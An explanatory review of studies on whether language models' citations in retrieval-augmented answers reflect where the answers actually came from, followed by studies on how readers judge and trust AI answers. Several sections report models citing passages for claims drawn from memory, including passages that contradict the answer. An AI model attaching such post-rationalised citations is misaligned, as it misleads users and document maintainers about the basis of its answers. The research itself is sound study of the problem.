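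Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal influence on it. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's night-life. Citing the first document is faithful if the model read the answer there, but not if it already knew the answer and looked for a document that agrees. A reader could tell from the citation that the answer came from memory only if the model cited the night-life document.

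### Adding a few words to another passage

Wallat and colleagues looked for such behaviour in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again.

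Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when the passage was random, 57 percent when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55 percent when the model had previously cited it for something else. This is good evidence that the model places citations partly by matching words. It is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory, because the passage the model originally cited was still available.

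van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a possible mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with either a supporting sentence or an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run to the other to see which ones changed the model's preference for starting a citation. The activation at the word "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect, although the question was the same in both runs. It seems to mark that the document mentions Uganda too. The activation at the answer itself was not among the most influential.

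Van Dort and Heuss made the components that promote citing 20 percent stronger. Over 90 percent of missing citations then appeared, and the accuracy of the answers barely changed. Citing therefore seems to run largely in parallel with answering in this model. The evidence comes from one small model and short questions about single facts.

### Replacing a value in every passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested the origin of the answer itself:

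1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. A program looks for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
3. The program replaces that number with a false one everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
4. The model answers the question again.

If the second answer contains the false number, the model took it from the passages. If it contains the original number, the model must have relied on its memory, because that number is no longer in the input. The researchers discarded answers that contained neither number.

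One question was about when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The program replaced the year 1037 with 1866 throughout the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still answered that Tughril Beg founded the empire in 1037, and it cited passages 1 and 2, although both now gave a different year. For another question, the program changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967. The model answered "June 29, 1967" and cited two passages. That answer is absurd, but the citations correctly show where the year came from.

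The table covers 800 questions per model. The last two columns show how often the model attached a citation to the sentence containing the number.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share | Cited, if from memory | Cited, if from passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
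| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as to claims they took from the passages. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing from a citation about whether a claim came from memory or from a passage. Of the 441 Llama claims included in the citation count, 70 (15.9 percent) came from memory. Of the 428 that had a citation, 66 (15.4 percent) came from memory.

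The citation count leaves out answers that gave the false number but objected to it. Llama gave only five such answers, but Qwen2.5-14B gave 140. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, Qwen repeated the year and added that the dates seemed unusually high. Without those 140 answers, the share Qwen gave from memory rises from 13.3 to 20 percent (56 of 280).

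### What the replacement test measures

The shares depend on how far the new number is from the original. By default, the program shifted years from 1600 to 2029 by 18 to 40 years and multiplied numbers outside that range, which is why the Seljuk Empire's date moved by eight centuries. With shifts of only two to five years, the share from memory fell to 4.6 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5 percent for Qwen2.5-14B. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3 and 17.6 percent. As in the experiments with altered drug doses, models are more likely to reject a value that looks implausible. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures this resistance, and they regard the smallest shifts as the closest to a pure test of where an answer came from.

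The test can also misjudge where the first answer came from. Qwen2.5-7B may have taken 1037 from the passages the first time and used memory only when the altered passages gave an absurd year, in which case the test overcounts claims from memory. It probably undercounts them more often. Without any passages, the model could produce the original number for 220 of its claims, but it followed the altered passages on 191 of those. The original passages and the model's memory agreed on these 191 numbers, so either could have supplied them.

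A label also applies only to the number in a sentence. When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B named Jerry Reed and gave the film's year as 1977, although the year in the altered passages was 1952. The year came from memory, but the citations may correctly show where the model found the actor's name.

An earlier version of the test left the original numbers in the passages' titles, where the models could still read them. Correcting this lowered the share from 18.7 to 8.2 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3 to 15.7 percent for Llama. Other tests that replace names or numbers could have the same fault.

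### Checking software

Developers often check citations with a program that tests whether a passage implies a claim. Abbas and colleagues tried four such programs, and none was usefully better than chance at identifying whether a claim came from memory or from the passages. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with what it wrote.

That explanation fits ordinary use but not this experiment. After the replacement, none of the passages contained the remembered number, so a good checker should have rejected the citation. The programs failed to detect the changed number. With unaltered passages the problem is worse, because the citation does support the claim and even a perfect support checker would accept it.

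A better signal came from comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, this signal picked out the one from memory about 79 percent of the time, on average across the six models. But it mostly detects what a model knows, rather than what it used to answer. Even at the best setting, fewer than half of the flagged claims had come from memory.

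### Four words about the Joker

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the 2024 experiment with smaller models and added a control. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

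The control repeats the run without the added words:

effect = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | no words added)

If the model had not cited the passage before, the second term is zero, because removing the added words restores the original input and the software always picks the most likely token. The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, because their citation rate with the added words looks alarming on its own. If any citation of the passage counts, Qwen2.5-7B cited these passages in 100 percent of cases without the added words and in 79 to 90 percent with them, depending on the set of questions.

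Khan and Bhuyan then used previously uncited passages to test whether training changes this behaviour. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows how often each model cited the altered passage for the claim.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
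|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the original model's results on Wikipedia-based questions as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. That rate matches two of the three sets, but the combined rate is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight.

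None of the agents was reliably better than the original model. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The only clear difference was that R-Search did three points worse on RAGTruth.

The agents had to answer from five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results therefore do not rule out an improvement when the agents search for themselves.

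The Joker example also has a more charitable reading. The instructions told the model to use only the passages, and the altered episode summary contained the words of the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies.

### Why rewards for right answers leave citations alone

Suppose that during training a model writes "Heath Ledger [1]" in one attempt and "Heath Ledger [4]" in another, and only one of the citations is honest. A program compares the name with a reference answer and gives both attempts a reward of 1, so training reinforces both citations equally.

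The same follows from the mathematics. The probability of a reply is P(answer) × P(citation | answer). Let R be the reward, which depends only on the answer, and let ∇ stand for the change in a quantity when the weights change slightly. The average push that training gives to the choice of citation is

R × Σ P(citation | answer) × ∇ log P(citation | answer) = R × ∇ Σ P(citation | answer) = R × ∇1 = 0

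The sum runs over all possible citations, whose probabilities always add up to 1, so the push is zero. Citing can still change as a side effect, because the same weights produce both the answer and the citation. But nothing steers that change towards honest citation, and in R-Search citing may have changed for the worse.

Some newer training methods reward citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward for citations that point to a real search result and that another model judges to support the claim. The reward in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) depends on whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, with a deduction for irrelevant citations so that an agent cannot score well by citing everything. Both rewards measure whether the citations support the answer, so a model can earn the full reward by recalling an answer and then finding a page that agrees with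 it.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the added words. This would discourage word matching, but a model could pass and still answer from memory. Rewarding models for following replaced numbers would more directly target where the answer comes from. However, it has a serious drawback, because it would also teach models to repeat false values, such as 1967 for the iPhone's release.

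### Does origin matter if the page agrees?

One reply is that readers need a source that supports the answer and don't need to know how the model reached it. Historians often remember a date and then look up a reference for it, and few people would call the reference dishonest. Earlier research on citations reflects a similar view. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) describes a method that finds web pages after a model has written its text, then edits the text to match them.

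This reply seems right for the capital of Germany. Anyone who opens a reliable page and finds "Berlin" there has what they need. The reply is less convincing if pages disagree and the model's memory determines which one the model cites.

Suppose a search for the default number of trees in a random forest returns scikit-learn's current page, which gives 100, and the 2018 OpenML record, which gives 10. A model that remembers 10 can answer 10 and cite the OpenML record. The citation would pass a check of whether the source supports the answer, even though the model chose that source because it matched an outdated memory.

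A supporting page is stronger evidence for an answer when such pages are harder to find for wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers correctly from memory 70 percent of the time and that a supporting page can be found for 95 percent of its right answers. If one can be found for only 5 percent of its wrong answers, 98 percent of the supported answers are right. If old manuals and tutorials raise that 5 percent to 60 percent, only 79 percent are right. For software defaults, a citation chosen to fit the model's memory may therefore add little evidence that the answer is right.

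Where an answer came from also matters to anyone who maintains documents. A company that corrects a number in its manual expects its assistant to give the new one. The replacement test simulates this kind of update. In the default setting, Llama still gave the old number in about one case in six, and it nearly always cited passages that now contained a different one.

Wallat and colleagues add that in law and medicine the sources can be too complex for readers to check easily. Such readers may take the citation as a sign that the model used the source, but a post-rationalised citation is attached to an answer that came from the model's memory.

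### Evidence on commercial assistants

The replacement test used small models with at most 14 billion parameters and public weights. No published study appears to have run it on a current commercial assistant. Abbas and colleagues' detector needs token probabilities, which leading commercial models do not provide, but the replacement itself requires only control over the passages.

The result of such a test is hard to predict. The share from memory rose with size among the Qwen models, which suggests that larger models would do worse. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always adopted the false document in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, although it measured answers, not citations.

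Facts that change after a model's training provide a natural replacement test, because the world has altered the value. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and several models with public weights. On questions that asked for a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers. These citations fail the support test, so a reader who opened the page would notice the error.

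Using its own web search, Luna cited a page that contradicted its answer in 2.6 percent of graded answers about changed facts and in none about unchanged facts. Luna could still have answered from memory about the unchanged facts, since a remembered value also agrees with the page when nothing has changed.

Outdated answers can also come from a source or from the question itself. In one test, Luna had to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores took over. It ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, confirmed the claim and cited an outdated article on PayPal's site. Chriss's name could have come from the search excerpt, from memory or from the question.

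One open model, gemma-4-31b, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the right page among search results, but none when Walters and colleagues put that page directly into the input.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They split the answers into single claims and compared each with the pages the assistant had retrieved. At least 15 to 20 percent of claims had no support in any retrieved page and probably came from memory. In ChatGPT's answers, an automated judge rated these claims 2.84 out of 5 for factuality on average, compared with 3.47 for claims that the adjacent citation supported.

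That share doesn't measure how often citations are post-rationalised, because a claim that matches its cited page may also have come from memory. A missing citation doesn't always mean that a claim came from memory, either. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims were supported only by pages that the assistant had retrieved but did not cite.

The same uncertainty applies to Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results. Oumi, an AI startup, collected these answers in late 2025 and again in early 2026, and used automated judges to compare each sentence with the linked pages. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the links did not fully support rose from 37 percent with Gemini 2 to 56 percent with Gemini 3. Part of those answers must have come from somewhere other than the linked pages, but the check cannot show whether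 it came from the model's memory or from a page that was not linked.

Memory can also determine which pages an assistant reads. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial research, 26.7 percent of the pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that had not appeared in its earlier searches. It went straight to well-known sources such as the US securities regulator's site. This is often sensible, and the model may still have taken its numbers from the pages. But addresses from memory failed to load more often than those from search.

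AI companies can guarantee less about where an answer came from than their descriptions may suggest. When Anthropic (2025) launched a citation feature for software developers, it described the citations as references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses". Anthropic's technical documentation, *Citations*, guarantees only that each citation contains a valid pointer to a document the developer supplied.

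## How readers judge answers they cannot check

A citation is weak evidence of where an answer came from, and many answers have none. Readers who cannot check an answer have to judge it by its wording, its length and any links or warnings beside it.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge answers they cannot check by comparing readers' confidence in an answer with the model's own confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini on short-answer trivia questions.

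For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". The model also wrote an explanation of each answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people rated 40 answers each.

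### Calibration error

Readers are well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers to which they give an 80 percent chance are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far they are from this. It groups ratings of similar confidence into bins and adds up the errors:

ECE = Σ (share of ratings in the bin) × |average confidence − share of answers that are right|

Suppose a reader rates ten answers. The reader gives six of them a 90 percent chance of being right, and three of those are right. The other four get 60 percent, and two are right. The error is

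0.6 × |0.90 − 0.50| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28

If the reader had given all ten answers 50 percent, the ECE would be zero, but the ratings wouldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right one had the higher rating. Random ratings would score 50 percent.

| Model | ECE of the model | ECE of readers | Pairs ranked correctly by the model | Pairs ranked correctly by readers |
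|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 78% | 59% |

The *calibration gap* is the difference between the readers' error and the model's. It was about 0.16 for GPT-3.5 but only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by being too confident.

Some of that overconfidence may come from the questions, which the researchers chose to cover the whole range of model confidence. This made the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini answered 85 percent of a larger trivia sample correctly, but only 63 percent of the questions in the experiment. Someone used to the model's normal accuracy would have rated its answers too highly. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers ranked pairs only slightly better than chance. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject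 did not do reliably better.

### More words, more confidence

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in those with no explanation. But they ranked 54 percent of pairs correctly with long explanations and 57 percent with none, so the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

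Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage long explanations, though their experiment did not test this. Developers train chat models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones.

### When the explanation is wrong

An earlier experiment measured what happens when people rely on a wrong explanation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using claims that players of a game had written to fool others. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, judged 78 percent of the claims correctly. The table shows how often people were right, by what they saw and whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right verdict.

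| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The passages and the explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged 74 percent of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanations and 73 percent with passages. Explanations took them one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for passages. But people who saw a wrong explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. The passages gave evidence without a verdict, so readers had to reach their own, which took longer but left them less exposed to ChatGPT's mistakes.

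Which of the two is better depends on how accurate the model is. If a is the share of claims it judges correctly, readers are right in

87a + 35(1 − a) percent of cases with explanations

79a + 54(1 − a) percent of cases with passages

Readers would score the same with explanations as with passages if the model were right about 70 percent of the time. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 95 percent of the time, they would score 84 percent with explanations and 78 percent with passages. But readers given explanations would still accept about two thirds of the model's errors.

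### Links that few people check

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether citations make people trust answers more. In the experiment, 303 people each asked GPT-4 ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. Some groups saw relevant citations, while for others the researchers took them at random from earlier participants' questions.

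Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be reliable. GPT-4 had not used even the relevant links, because the researchers found them by searching Google for text it had already written.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence is thin. In their statistical model, having citations added 0.39 points and making them random took away 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. They do not report a separate test of whether that gain differs from zero. They also treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, so the results are less certain than they appear.

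Participants checked the citations on only 10 percent of the answers that had any. Checking meant holding the pointer over a citation to see its web address, which takes far less effort than reading the page. Answers with checked citations had lower trust ratings, but checking may not have lowered trust, because participants chose what to check and may have chosen answers they already doubted.

In surveys, people describe themselves as more careful. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots. About 95 percent said they verified answers at least some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. The 95 percent could include people who check only one answer in ten.

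### An answer about the wrong problem

A much larger experiment also found that links raise trust, though only slightly. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers that Google's AI had written to nine search queries, on subjects like gun control and vaccines. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale for qualities like accuracy and completeness. Adding links raised the average rating by 0.09 points.

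In some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. This did not detectably change participants' trust, even in the first answer they saw, on which they spent the most time. The other links still worked, so the result does not show how readers would react if every link was bad. In Ding and colleagues' study, answers with random links, all of them irrelevant, received lower ratings than answers with relevant links.

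One of Google's answers, to a query about government policy to fight inflation, wrongly included raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against deflation. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links significantly raised trust in this answer, although the article's title could have alerted readers to the mistake.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

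If readers cannot see the model's confidence, the model could state it. In the experiment on length, Steyvers and colleagues also had each model write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of its actual confidence. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording.

The researchers then simulated an honest model by keeping only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept ratings of "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was at most 65 percent, "somewhat sure" between 65 and 75 percent, and "sure" above that.

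With matched wording, readers' calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15 for GPT-3.5, from 0.29 to 0.23 for PaLM 2, and from 0.17 to 0.11 for GPT-4o mini. The error for GPT-4o mini was lower than the model's own. Readers ranked 65 to 69 percent of pairs correctly, up from about 60 percent. The researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data, so the results look somewhat better than they would be in practice. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations.

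Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. It helped them tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they did not know enough to correct them. Across these experiments, participants kept the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model's original answer. A warning is probably more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

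The method also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. A model may be highly confident when it wrongly gives scikit-learn's newer default of 100 trees for release 0.20, and matching the wording to that confidence would make the wrong answer begin with "I am sure".

### Colours, percentages and diagrams

Small changes in how an answer expresses uncertainty can affect how much readers rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

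Li and Aral highlighted statements by hand, in green if a valid reference supported the statement and in orange if they found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower on trust than those with both colours, so the orange-only version probably accounts for most of the drop. No version had only green, so the experiment cannot establish Li and Aral's conclusion that showing high confidence also lowers trust. They did not measure whether highlighting helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

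Confidence percentages look precise, but people disagree about what they mean. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users and found that some read the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked.

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one scripted chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions had a confidence label, a percentage or source icons. These had a small effect on people's impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever version they saw.

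Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays lead to better decisions. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Everyone could open links and search Google before accepting or rejecting an answer.

| Display of uncertainty | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
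| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A diagram with a score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shading on each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed the share of correct decisions. Shading each word made people agree with the model more often, even though the shading was meant to point out doubtful parts. It was based on token probabilities, which can be high for a false value. People who saw the diagram searched on 25 percent of questions instead of 34 percent. Each display used a different way of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of detail from the effect of the estimates.

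In the most encouraging result, the group with no display, who had links and a search engine, accepted right answers much more often than wrong ones. They still accepted about half the wrong answers, and one participant who said they carefully verified everything decided correctly on only half the questions.

### The pull of an exact number

The sentence "The default value of `n_estimators` in `RandomForestClassifier` is 100" has no explanation and may have no link to a source, but its exact number may still make it more convincing. People often say "about a hundred" from memory and give an exact figure when they have looked it up, so a reader may take an exact figure as a sign that someone checked.

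This rule fails for a language model, whose guesses can be as exact as the values it copies from a manual.

No published experiment appears to have compared exact and rounded values in a model's answers, so the idea that exact numbers add to readers' trust is an inference. Most of Warren and colleagues' eight interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high" and found them more exact, but they were judging confidence scores, not facts. Ding and colleagues found that participants rated their trust 0.37 points higher for answers to factual questions than for other answers. However, participants may have already known some of those facts, and the researchers did not separate answers with numbers from the rest.

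Readers, however, had the least confidence in the shortest answers, so they might trust a bare number less than the same number with a paragraph of reasons. To measure how exactness affects trust, researchers would have to keep the length constant and vary only how exact the number is, in both right and wrong answers.

A bare number, such as a wrong default value, also gives readers less to check than an explanation does, because it can't contradict itself. When participants in a study by Si and colleagues rejected a wrong explanation, they most often did so because it contradicted itself (41 percent of cases). For example, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.
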